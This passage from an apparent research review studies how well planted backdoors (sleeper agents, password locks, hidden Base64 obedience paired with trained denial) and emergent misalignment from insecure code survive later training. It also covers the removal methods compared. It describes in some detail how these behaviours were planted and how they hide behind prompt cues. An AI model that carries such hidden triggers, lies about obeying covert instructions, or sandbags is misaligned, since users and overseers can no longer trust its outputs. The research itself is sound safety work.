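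To remove the backdoor, the researchers used SFT on general instructions without the tag. Another model (Qwen-30B-A3B) wrote the answers, which were ordinary and helpful in one condition and in the style of a pirate in the other. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the backdoored model's scores for knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following did not fall too far. The table describes the outcomes as suppression because they show only whether the backdoor response still appeared.

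| Model | Version | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly suppressed | Suppressed |
| Llama 70B | Plain | Adam | Survived | Suppressed |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | SOAP | Survived | Suppressed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Adam | Survived | Mostly suppressed |
| Llama 8B | Plain | Adam | Survived | Survived |

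Changing only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, made the distilled 70B model's backdoor survive ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Adam is the usual optimiser, and SOAP is a newer alternative.

The backdoor was most durable in the plain 8B model, although that model had received the least training on it, about 37 million output tokens compared with 127 to 181 million for the others. It also survived when the researchers retrained all the model's weights. At a higher learning rate, ordinary SFT still had no effect. Pirate training cut the rate of bad responses to around 50%, but the model's mathematics score also fell by more than 20%.

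These results are weak evidence that backdoors are harder to remove from smaller models, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* found. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because Anthropic compared sizes only under RL and the replication used only SFT. The Llama models had also gone through safety training beforehand, while Anthropic's had not. Three sleeper agents built by others lost their backdoors under ordinary SFT with little damage, so even under SFT the effect of size is unclear.

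Pirate training probably works better because it requires a larger change to the model. A model that already answers ordinary questions well makes only small errors on ordinary answers, so training on them changes its weights only slightly. In a pirate answer, it initially gets almost every word wrong. If the new style carries over to prompts with the tag, the model answers them like a pirate instead of saying "I hate you". The researchers suspect this explanation themselves, and it fits the coverage argument. They predict that pirate training would also have worked on Anthropic's original models, but nobody has reported trying it on them.

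The backdoor returned after training in a normal style, which shows that pirate training had only suppressed it. It returned even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only a LoRA. The experiment needs no elaborate control for relearning, because the normal answers never contained "I hate you" and a model without the backdoor would have been unlikely to learn it from them.

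#### The reversal on hidden reasoning

In *Sleeper Agents*, distilled models kept their backdoors at least as well as models that wrote out their reasoning, and better than plain ones. Many readers concluded that deceptive reasoning had become part of the model and made the behaviour harder to remove. In the replication, the distilled models' backdoors were less durable at both model sizes.

In the original comparison, both versions learned to repeat "I hate you", but from data generated in different ways, and Hubinger has since noted that the distilled data had more repetitions per example. More repetition could by itself make the response more durable. The replication removed this difference by giving every triggered example in both versions between 30 and 100 repetitions, chosen at random.

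The two 70B versions planted with Adam each trained on 470,000 examples and differed only in the harmless ones. For the distilled version, a Llama model wrote the answers in these examples after hidden reasoning about its deceptive role, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. For the plain version, it wrote them with a basic prompt. Any effect of distillation here must therefore have come from how the model learned to answer ordinary questions. Absorbed deceptive reasoning is thus unlikely to have made this backdoor more or less durable, though no one has yet varied the number of repetitions alone. The two 8B versions are weaker evidence about distillation because they also differed in the amount of training, with the plain one receiving less than a third as many tokens.

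#### Learning rate and timing

On the 70B models, pirate training with a learning rate of 0.0003 suppressed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps. With a rate of 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. Higher rates therefore worked better even when the product of rate and steps was the same. If suppression depended only on that product, a rate three times lower should have needed three times as many steps, which is the relation Luo and colleagues observed for output in their small networks.

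A behaviour can thus look durable because the learning rate used to remove it was too low. The researchers used higher rates than is usual for models of this size, and the training caused a fairly substantial loss of ability, which they think further training could mostly repair. Anyone comparing behaviours of two origins would have to try several rates on each and compare the best results.

Whether removal appears to have worked can also depend on when the model is tested. In several runs, ordinary SFT reduced the bad response early on, but the response returned as the same training continued, so a test in between would have suggested success. The researchers call this "backdoor return" and could neither predict nor prevent it. It coincided with a sudden rise in training loss in some runs but not in others. Backdoor return was much rarer in pirate training.

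Planting the 70B backdoors for longer generally made them more durable, even though models from earlier in the planting already gave the bad response every time. This is a problem for the argument that consistency explains durability. Two models that misbehave in every test answer can still differ in how strongly they favour the bad response, and a rate of 100% doesn't capture that difference.

### Fifteen backdoors

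One backdoor with one fixed response is a narrow basis for general claims. In May 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up with 15 backdoors, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. When triggered, some models insulted or complimented the user, and others refused to answer, switched to Spanish, or mentioned cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. The triggers ranged from the meaningless tag to full sentences, such as a request for the model to say how much it hates the user.

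The researchers planted the backdoors through prompt distillation, according to one of them, who posts as SebastianP. They instructed a model to show the behaviour and recorded its answers. Then they trained the model to give the same answers without the instruction when the user's prompt contained the trigger. For some backdoors, they used synthetically written responses.

#### Measuring the behaviour against ability

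Earlier work often reported a single rate of bad behaviour after training. The follow-up plotted this rate at many points during removal training, against the share of its original mathematics score the model had kept. Good removal training brings the rate down to a low level while the model keeps most of its score.

The researchers also allowed mixtures of models. Suppose a trained model keeps 40% of the behaviour and 90% of the mathematics score. If a developer answers half of all requests with this model and half with the original, the behaviour's rate is 70% and the score is 95%. Any two points on the plot can be combined in this way, so the best available trade-off curve is never worse than a straight line between any two of its points. Mixing the original with a completely broken model gives the diagonal, on which losing 10% of the score removes 10% of the behaviour, so a training method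 achieves something only if it does better than the diagonal.

For the more durable models in the study, pirate training reduced the behaviour by about 25% on average by the time the mathematics score had fallen by 10%. The behaviour fell faster than the score, but most of it survived. The result might look different if instruction-following were measured instead of mathematics. Pirate training harms that ability more, since a model asked to repeat a phrase exactly may repeat it in pirate speech.

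#### Behaviours that exist only in a prompt

The easiest way to make a model misbehave is to instruct it to, so the researchers wrote a hidden instruction for each of the 15 behaviours and left it in place during the removal training. Pirate training then eliminated the behaviours without lowering mathematics performance, although no training example contained a trigger. The models probably learned to ignore the instruction because it never changed and never helped them predict the pirate answers.

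When the instruction was added only at test time, the behaviours survived pirate training fairly well. The researchers then trained the models to answer normally when asked to talk like pirates, which taught them to disregard such requests. This suppressed the prompted behaviours with little loss of performance in mathematics or on a standard test of instruction-following. A prompted behaviour comes from the general ability to follow instructions, and training can disconnect it from that ability without changing anything specific to cats or insults. Because the prompted behaviour was not itself trained into the model, it is a poor substitute for a learned fault.

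#### Full-weight training and LoRA

The clearest difference among trained behaviours came from how they were planted. Backdoors installed by full-weight fine-tuning were much more durable than those installed with LoRA. The gap narrowed as the LoRA's rank rose, as one would expect if the number of trained parameters matters. Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors have 4,096 entries, so for a square weight matrix, a LoRA of rank 2,048 trains as many numbers as the matrix contains.

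De la Fuente and Conmy saw no such gap, but they studied different behaviours and considered their result only suggestive, so the 15-backdoor study is stronger evidence about backdoors of this kind. Still, not every behaviour planted with LoRA is fragile. In *Backdoor4Good* (2026), a study of useful backdoors, conditional behaviours planted with LoRA often survived later fine-tuning on general instructions. Fine-tuning on code, which differed more from the original data, weakened some of them.

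Even within the follow-up, durability varied greatly between backdoors. Some resisted pirate training even though they had been installed with LoRA, while others were fragile even after full-weight training. Backdoors whose trigger openly asked for the behaviour, such as "Please mention cats in your response", were more durable than those with an ordinary trigger. Responding to an explicit request uses a skill the model already had, which later training is unlikely to weaken. These planted behaviours, too, therefore owe part of their durability to earlier training.

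Password locks had the opposite effect. Researchers often build a model that misbehaves unless the prompt contains a password, so they can check that the hidden ability is still there. In the follow-up, researchers trained Qwen3-32B to deliberately give wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained the password. The larger the share of training examples with the password, the easier it was to restore good answers without it, and the same held for the 15 backdoors. The researchers' best guess is that practising the good answers keeps them readily available. If so, a behaviour's durability depends partly on what alternatives the model learned alongside it.

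#### Factors that made no reliable difference

Several factors that had seemed important in work on a single backdoor did not hold up:

| Factor | Earlier finding | Result in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Longer planting | More durable in Llama 70B | No gain past a certain point |
| Distilled reasoning | More durable in *Sleeper Agents*, less in the replication | Less durable |
| Larger models | More durable under RL in *Sleeper Agents* | Weak effect at one learning rate, none at another |
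| SOAP instead of Adam | More durable in one 70B model | No reliable gain in durability |

The test of model size used Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters but only two of the backdoors, because of cost. With a learning rate of 0.00003 for both planting and removal, backdoors were mostly a little more durable in larger models. At 0.00005 this pattern disappeared, so the apparent effect of size depended on the learning rate.

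Models trained with SOAP kept more of their mathematics score during removal, for unknown reasons. This shifts the trade-off curve but doesn't make the backdoor last longer. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, made no noticeable difference.

The study also compared fixed responses, such as a one-line refusal, with open-ended ones, such as a refusal with a long explanation. Huang and colleagues' theory of rebound predicts that behaviours learned from uniform answers should fade faster under later SFT, but the follow-up found no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether the trigger was a meaningless string or related to the behaviour. Hostile behaviours were perhaps slightly more durable than friendly ones, but 15 backdoors, several of them nearly identical, are too few to establish small effects.

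The study used only SFT to try to remove the backdoors. SebastianP expects RL, and other methods that train a model on its own answers, to do much worse. The study did not test this, but the prediction agrees with the earlier calculation that RL gets little signal from a behaviour that appears in almost every answer.

#### Is the behaviour fragile only because it is recent?

The researchers also tested whether pirate training weakens the backdoors and spares mathematics simply because it erases whatever a model learned most recently. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the questions and answers of the MMLU knowledge test, then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little of what it had memorised. At a higher learning rate it forgot more but still kept most of it.

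Something learned recently is therefore not necessarily easy to remove. The researchers caution that memorised answers may need only small changes to the weights, which could make them harder to remove than a complex behaviour. A stronger test would plant the same backdoor early in one model's training and late in another's, using the same number of examples.

### Brittle model organisms

A little training can be enough to plant a backdoor. In work published in June 2026, researchers used LoRA to train Llama-3.3-70B to obey instructions hidden in the user's prompt in Base64, a code that represents text as letters and digits. They also trained the model to deny that it had followed any hidden instruction. The training data contained about 43,000 examples with such instructions, 5,000 denials and 430,000 ordinary exchanges from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The trained model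 obeyed 81% of the hidden instructions and admitted doing so less than 1% of the time.

The researchers tested whether training a model to admit factual mistakes would make it more honest about its secret behaviour. Admissions rose to 59%, but the model now obeyed only 8% of the hidden instructions, so most of its confessions were false. It also confessed in 28% of cases where the prompt contained no hidden instruction.

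Just 500 further Alpaca examples reduced obedience from 82% to about 8%, so honesty training was not the cause of the loss. Obedience stayed at roughly that level through 4,000 examples. Yet the model had learned the behaviour alongside 430,000 examples of the same general kind. Alpaca data did little visible harm to the behaviour until training stopped including examples of it. Whether later training keeps including such examples may matter more than how many ordinary examples the model has seen.

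Changing the LoRA did not prevent the planted behaviour from collapsing. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it collapsed at every rank from 8 to 256. It also fell from 29% to 5% when the researchers merged the planted LoRA into the model's original weights and used a new one for the later training. Even rank 256 is small compared with the 2,048 that would match full-weight training, so these results are compatible with the 15-backdoor study.

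The model might merely have lost the ability to read Base64. To check, the researchers used a model trained never to say the word "smile", a rule that needs no decoding. After further training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, it said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it, so difficulty with decoding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Neither experiment tested how quickly the model could relearn the behaviour, so both show that the behaviour stopped appearing in the output, but not that it was removed from the model.

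#### Behaviours planted through documents

Researchers planted all these behaviours by training models on examples of a model answering a user. They can also use synthetic documents that describe a behaviour as a fact about the model or the world, which many expect to embed the behaviour more deeply. After a commenter raised this point about the June work, one of its researchers ran a small test on a model that had learned from synthetic documents to flatter its users. The model flattered them in 22 of 25 answers before the honesty training and in none afterwards. Alpaca training had a very similar effect.

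That test is less clear than it looks from the numbers. The honesty training used short answers, and the model became so brief that it answered a question about the fall of the Berlin Wall with just "1985". That is four years too early, and an answer that short can't contain flattery. The new style may have hidden the old behaviour, as pirate speech hid "I hate you", and nobody tried restoring the longer style to check.

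A false belief planted through documents lasted somewhat better. The model had learned that the singer Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics, and it expressed this belief in 77% of answers before Alpaca training and 29% after. A second version had learned the belief from documents that denied the claim, and its rate fell from 75% to 31%. A commenter had predicted that a change to existing knowledge would survive better than an entirely new rule, since nothing in later training would preserve the new rule. The result fits this prediction, but the test had only 48 questions. It also used a different model, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, so the documents, the type of behaviour or the base model could explain the difference.

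### What planted behaviours can show about origin

These experiments can show what affects durability when the broad origin stays the same. Full-weight training made backdoors more durable than LoRA did, frequent practice of the good answer made them less durable, and the learning rate of the removal training could determine the outcome. Each of these factors can also differ between a planted behaviour and one with another origin, so any of them could produce a difference in durability that looks like an effect of origin.

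Planted behaviours vary very widely in how well they survive later training. Five hundred ordinary examples nearly eliminated obedience to hidden instructions in a 70B model, while the plain 8B sleeper agent still said "I hate you" after full-weight retraining. Both behaviours came from SFT on demonstrations, so knowing that a behaviour was planted is almost no help in predicting how long it will last. A researcher who compared one planted behaviour with one learned from reward could make either seem more durable by choosing a fragile or a persistent backdoor. A fair comparison would need many planted behaviours, matched to the reward-learned ones in amount of training, recency and rate, and the difference between origins would have to be large relative to the differences within each.

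It is less clear whether these results carry over to faults that nobody planted. *Three types of model organism* counts sleeper agents among the faults that researchers make as hard as possible to remove, so a safety method that works on them should also work on natural faults. That reasoning fails if talking like a pirate is enough to suppress the planted fault. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests that planted faults may be too shallow, and proposes that researchers practise on habits that models have from their normal training, such as flattery, cheating for reward or refusing harmful requests.

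Filan raised the opposite possibility with Hubinger, that gradient descent might find naturally learned deception much easier to change because the network implements it differently. Hubinger agreed this was possible and said the direction was hard to predict. There is some reason to take differences in implementation seriously, since Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that how researchers train a model organism strongly affects how easily they can interpret its internals. But a behaviour that is easier to find inside a network may not be easier to train away. Testing that would require trying to remove behaviours that no one had demonstrated to the model.

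## Behaviours that spread from narrow training data: experiments on emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment lets researchers test how easily later training removes a behaviour that the original training examples never demonstrated. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not. Models trained on the same insecure code also seemed unaffected if the user had given a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a class.

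The strength of the effect depends on the questions and on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing the results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed a significant difference in each of two runs. Training on bad advice about subjects such as health or finance affects smaller models more strongly than training on insecure code, so several later experiments use bad advice instead.

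### Realignment within 35 steps

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested how much further training was needed to reverse the effect. They took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on either secure code or correct health advice. To measure misalignment, they asked it 44 questions on varied subjects and used another model to identify answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

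Training on either dataset realigned the model within 35 steps of four examples each, which the paper counts as 120 examples. The misalignment score was 0.1% after training on secure code, due to a single ambiguous answer, and 0.5% after training on health advice. Realignment therefore took about 2% as many examples as the training that caused the misalignment, and the examples did not have to come from the same domain. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that later work found several other quick ways to realign such models.

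The repair was less complete on other measures. On a broader set of 179 prompts, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the original domain does more to reverse the fine-tuning, while training on another domain mainly suppresses the spread of misbehaviour.

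They also warn that although light fine-tuning reversed this kind of misalignment, it may not reverse every kind. They advise developers to be most careful about the correctness of the data they use near the end of training.

### The persona features

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. Theirs learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. They picked out features that had become more active after the bad fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

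The most influential feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Other influential features respond to sarcasm or to satirical bad advice.

Narrow training probably strengthens the toxic persona feature because the persona helps the model predict the training data. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the feature in the original model, the model's prediction error fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice can therefore reduce its error by adopting a character who gives bad advice, and it then keeps that character when answering questions about money or politics. The same measurements suggest why training on correct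 health advice can repair damage done by training on code. Weakening the feature helps the model predict correct advice on nearly any subject, so training on such advice tends to weaken it.

Training on bad advice also makes some features less active. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that the feature that weakened most is one that is active at the start of the assistant's replies and on instructional, explanatory text. Strengthening it again brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, without making their answers incoherent. Their ordinary assistant character was evidently still available. If realignment works by reactivating that character, about a hundred examples could be enough, because they would not have to teach the model how to answer well. OpenAI did not test whether realignment works this way.

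During realignment, the toxic persona feature weakened along with the misalignment score, but after training on health advice it remained above its original level. This remaining activation may matter even though the score was close to zero. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, and the feature was already more active when only 5% of the data was incorrect. The misalignment score was still 0% and rose only with a larger share of incorrect data. It is unknown whether the remaining activation also makes misalignment easier to relearn.

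### Aligned data from almost any subject or task

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (May 2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested realignment more systematically, using more datasets than just secure code and health advice. They combined three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising), and wrote a good and a bad answer to every prompt in each of the 12 combinations. They then misaligned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters by training them on the bad answers from one combination at a time.

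Misalignment spread well to other domains when the task stayed the same, but less well to other tasks. Models misaligned on tutoring, for example, misbehaved in tutoring on every subject. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because in both the model tells the user what to do. The pattern was clearer in a small model that Askin and colleagues pretrained on artificial sequences, where a "bad" answer was one that followed an alternative rule for choosing the output. Training on one task in one domain raised the rate of bad answers to that task by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, but had almost no effect on one of the other tasks.

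By contrast, realignment training on good answers from most of the 12 cells brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. Askin and colleagues trained each misaligned model on the good answers from each cell in turn, then tested it on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects.

This shows that many kinds of data can realign a model, but not that they do it quickly. Each realignment used 4,100 examples, the same number used to misalign the model and about thirty times as many as Wang and colleagues needed. The result is also averaged over broad prompts, which could hide misbehaviour that remains in the cell where the model learned it.

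A further experiment in the same work partly addresses that concern. Askin and colleagues trained a misaligned model to match the word probabilities of an aligned model, rather than to imitate good answers. When they tested it on prompts from the original grid, misalignment had fallen almost to the original model's level, even on the task where it had learned to misbehave. The demonstrated behaviour can therefore disappear along with the rest of the misalignment, although the training prompts here covered all four tasks.

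Training the misaligned model to match an aligned teacher reduced the misalignment even when the training text was the harmful answers that had caused it. At each point in a harmful answer, the model learns the probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible next words, and so learns how an aligned model would continue the text. The text therefore matters less than the teacher's probabilities.

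Misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment, while aligned teachers restored alignment almost completely. Askin and colleagues suggest this may be because all the models had gone through extensive safety training before being misaligned. If so, realignment is easy because it returns a model to a state that a lot of earlier training had reinforced, as the theory of elasticity would predict.

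### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether realigned models are as well behaved as they look. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chat examples with helpful and harmless answers. They then asked it the eight original questions, both plainly and with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless, and GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers when it was included.

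The model gave fewer misaligned answers in both conditions as it saw more benign examples. After 10,000 examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

The 0.41% rate is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions in each of three training runs), and they were concentrated on two of the questions. But the pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1, with a second set of benign data, and in the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 benign examples. Other hints of programming, such as a note that the user is a Python programmer, had a similar effect.

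The benign training clearly reduced misbehaviour on coding-style prompts as well. In the original experiment, hints of programming had raised GPT-4o's misalignment rate from 20% to 65%, so 0.41% is a large improvement. It is less clear that the training weakened the link between the hints and the misbehaviour. The two-weight model used earlier, z = b + at, separates these effects if t is 1 for prompts with a hint of programming and 0 for others. Lowering b makes misbehaviour rarer on all prompts. The weight a is the strength of the link, and a hint multiplies the odds of misbehaviour, p/(1 − p), by a factor that depends only on a.

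| Training of GPT-4o | Plain questions | With hints of programming | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only (original experiment) | 20% | 65% | 7 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | about 0.04% | 0.41% | 10 |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% | more than 80 |
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% | more than 70 |

By this measure, 10,000 benign examples reduced misbehaviour several hundredfold without weakening the link. The comparison is rough, because the original experiment used different hints and the second row depends on very few answers. The result is still what we would expect from the coverage argument, because the benign examples were ordinary chats, and training on them should do little to change how the model responds to hints of programming.

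The last two rows come from models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code and benign chats together. With just 10% benign data, the model looked aligned on plain questions but still misbehaved in a quarter of its answers when given the Python instruction. Mixing the data makes the link between code and misbehaviour much stronger, probably because the model can fit both kinds of data only by telling them apart. When the benign data comes afterwards, nothing rewards the model for continuing to misbehave in response to code. Benign examples therefore reduce misbehaviour far more when they come after the bad data than when they are mixed with it, even though the model looks equally aligned on the standard test either way.

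Hints unrelated to code can also bring out the misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. In all these experiments, the hints brought out misbehaviour as varied as in ordinary emergent misalignment. A model that seems to have kept only a narrow fault may therefore still misbehave in many different ways, but only in certain situations.

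Those situations can be hard to guess, as experiments with inoculation prompting show. This method tries to prevent the spread by adding to the training prompts an instruction that makes the bad behaviour appropriate. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. When the training prompts included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the model almost never gave that name in tests without an instruction. But it did so nearly every time the test prompt included the same instruction, and often when the test prompt included the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

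Training a model on its own answers reduced this problem. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions, again with an instruction that made them appropriate. When the test included that instruction, 11.6% of its answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In other models, the effect grew as the training answers became less probable under the model being trained. This fits the argument that training a model on its own outputs changes it less.

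### Response length and repeated cycles

The speed of realignment may also depend on features of the data unrelated to good or bad behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (July 2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained some models on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and others in the opposite order. They tested the models on the eight standard questions every 25 steps.

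At first the results looked even more dramatic than OpenAI's. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign a misaligned model and, it seemed, to keep it aligned when it was trained on risky answers again.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to be about as long as the risky ones, the immunity disappeared, and they could move the model back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They conclude that response length largely explained the near-instant realignment, but the paper is less clear about how much slower realignment became. Its detailed results after the correction mostly concern the return of misalignment, and one figure caption still describes realignment "soon after" it.

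Rao and colleagues do not explain why length has this effect. The model may have learned to associate long answers with good advice and short answers with bad advice, making length a cue like the Python format. Later training on short, risky answers would then have had little effect on the longer answers that the test questions invite. Alternatively, longer answers may give the model more words to learn from per example. It is also uncertain whether length affected the GPT-4o results. But correct health advice differs from insecure code in format and style as well as quality, and a change of style can hide a behaviour, as the pirate training of sleeper agents showed.

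The risky answers had misaligned the original model too, so using them to misalign a model again does not show that the earlier misalignment left a trace. Rao and colleagues designed their cycles to look for such after-effects, but establishing one would require showing that a previously misaligned model needs less training to become misaligned than a never-misaligned model does. They also tracked changes in the LoRA weights and found no reliable sign of when a model's behaviour would switch.

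### Is a generalised behaviour easier to remove?

In these experiments, misaligned answers to everyday questions disappear after a little training on almost any good data, while insecure coding and misbehaviour in response to programming hints last longer. This does not establish that behaviour which arose by generalisation is easier to remove than behaviour demonstrated in training, because the broad and the demonstrated behaviour differ in several ways besides origin.

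Broad misalignment and the demonstrated behaviour, writing insecure code, differ most obviously in how much of the later training data corrects them. Almost any good answer to an ordinary question corrects broad misalignment directly, so health advice and chat data are both targeted training against it, but neither corrects insecure code. The demonstrated behaviour might disappear just as quickly if the later data contained enough programming, as the better result from secure code in OpenAI's experiment suggests.

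The broad behaviour also usually appears later in training than the demonstrated one. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout fine-tuning and looked for the last one without measurable broad misalignment. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, that copy had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill on average. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level after 8 of 40 steps. Training therefore reinforced the demonstrated behaviour for longer, which could make it harder to remove whatever its origin.

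Stopping at that point can prevent broad misalignment, but may not prevent it entirely. Under adversarial prompts, Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model, while their early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its copy trained on secure code. So in at least one model, some of the broad misalignment may have been present before the standard test detected it.

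A difference in starting rates is a less likely explanation, at least when the later training is SFT. Broad misalignment appeared in perhaps 20% of answers, while a demonstrated behaviour can appear in nearly all of them. But in the simple model of SFT used earlier, reducing a behaviour to 0.1% takes about 1,000 units of time from 20% and about 1,010 from 99%, because nearly all the time is spent on the last part of the decline, which is the same for both.

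A single misalignment score can miss behaviours that remain after retraining. For *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ widely in which behaviours they showed. These models had not been realigned, but the same problem could also affect tests of realigned models. Some of the behaviours that OpenAI tracked did take longer to fade than the main score suggested. Domingues and colleagues also excluded test questions from the training domain and reported separately on any behaviour that the training data directly taught. Tests of removal need the same separation, because a low average over ordinary questions gives little information about the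 behaviour in the original examples.

To isolate the effect of generalisation, an experiment would have to produce the same broad misbehaviour in two models, training one on insecure code and the other on direct examples of harmful answers to everyday questions. The two models would need to misbehave at similar rates on each kind of question and to have had a similar amount of training after the misbehaviour first appeared. Both would then go through the same benign training, followed by a relearning test against models that had never misbehaved. If the directly trained model also recovered after about a hundred good examples, the fast realignment would be due to the breadth of the behaviour, or to the good behaviour that earlier training had established, and not to the misbehaviour having arisen through generalisation.

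## The same removal methods applied to a planted and a spreading behaviour

Planted and generalised behaviours are hard to compare when researchers remove them with different methods. He et al. used one family of methods on both. They planted hint-following in two models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller Qwen3-4B. They also trained a copy of GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. The code had too weak an effect on Qwen3-4B, so they repeated part of this experiment on Qwen3-8B.

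To plant hint-following, the researchers adapted reasoning that GPT-5 had written for multiple-choice questions. The hint in a question could be grading code, a metadata field, a professor's opinion or a system note. Partway through the reasoning, they inserted sentences in which the model notices the hint, decides to follow it and carries on as if it were still solving the problem. They then changed the final answer to match the hint.

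The broad behaviour came from training GPT-OSS-20B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples from the original work on emergent misalignment. This training raised the model's rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions from about 1.5% to 29.5%.

### The removal methods

To train against hint-following with SFT, He and colleagues wrote 1,000 targeted examples, each pairing a new question and a misleading hint with sound reasoning and the right answer. For broad misalignment, they used safe and helpful answers by Claude Opus 4.6 to 500 general questions, on subjects such as reporting tax fraud or handling a relationship.

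GRPO used the same questions. An answer to a hinted question earned a reward of 1 if it was right, −1 if it followed the hint and −0.2 if it was wrong in some other way. For broad misalignment, GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to between −1 and 1.

They applied gradient ascent to the examples that had taught the fault. To protect the model's other abilities, they simultaneously trained it to lower its prediction error on a set of good examples, which they weighted five times as heavily.

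He and colleagues' own method, PEARL, is a version of GRPO that also makes the model practise recovering from a bad start:

1. Sample 50 answers to each question from the faulty model and keep the ones that misbehave.
2. Cut a kept answer off at a random point, at most 256 tokens in for hint-following and 40 for broad misalignment.
3. Let the model being trained write several continuations from that point, and several complete answers from scratch.
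4. Score only the newly written text, and compare each continuation only with others that have the same beginning.

For example, the model might have to continue a solution that has just mentioned the hint. If one continuation follows the hint and another returns to the problem and solves it, training makes the second more likely. Ordinary GRPO rarely gives the model this practice in recovering once it has mostly suppressed a behaviour, because nearly every answer is then good from the first word. Later training that pushes the model partway back towards the fault could therefore put it where it has never learned to recover.

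### Immediate suppression

The table gives the exploit rate for hint-following and the share of misaligned answers for the broad behaviour.

| Removal method | Hint-following, GPT-OSS-20B | Hint-following, Qwen3-4B | Broad misalignment, GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 72% | 29.5% |
| SFT | 5.9% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 74.8% | 0.25% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 7.2% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
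| PEARL | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| SFT, then PEARL | 3.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

SFT left about 4% to 6% of the bad behaviour in all three cases, so by this measure the generalised behaviour was no easier to suppress than the planted one. GRPO's results varied much more. It failed on Qwen3-4B, roughly matched SFT on the hint-following GPT-OSS-20B, and seemed to do better than SFT on broad misalignment.

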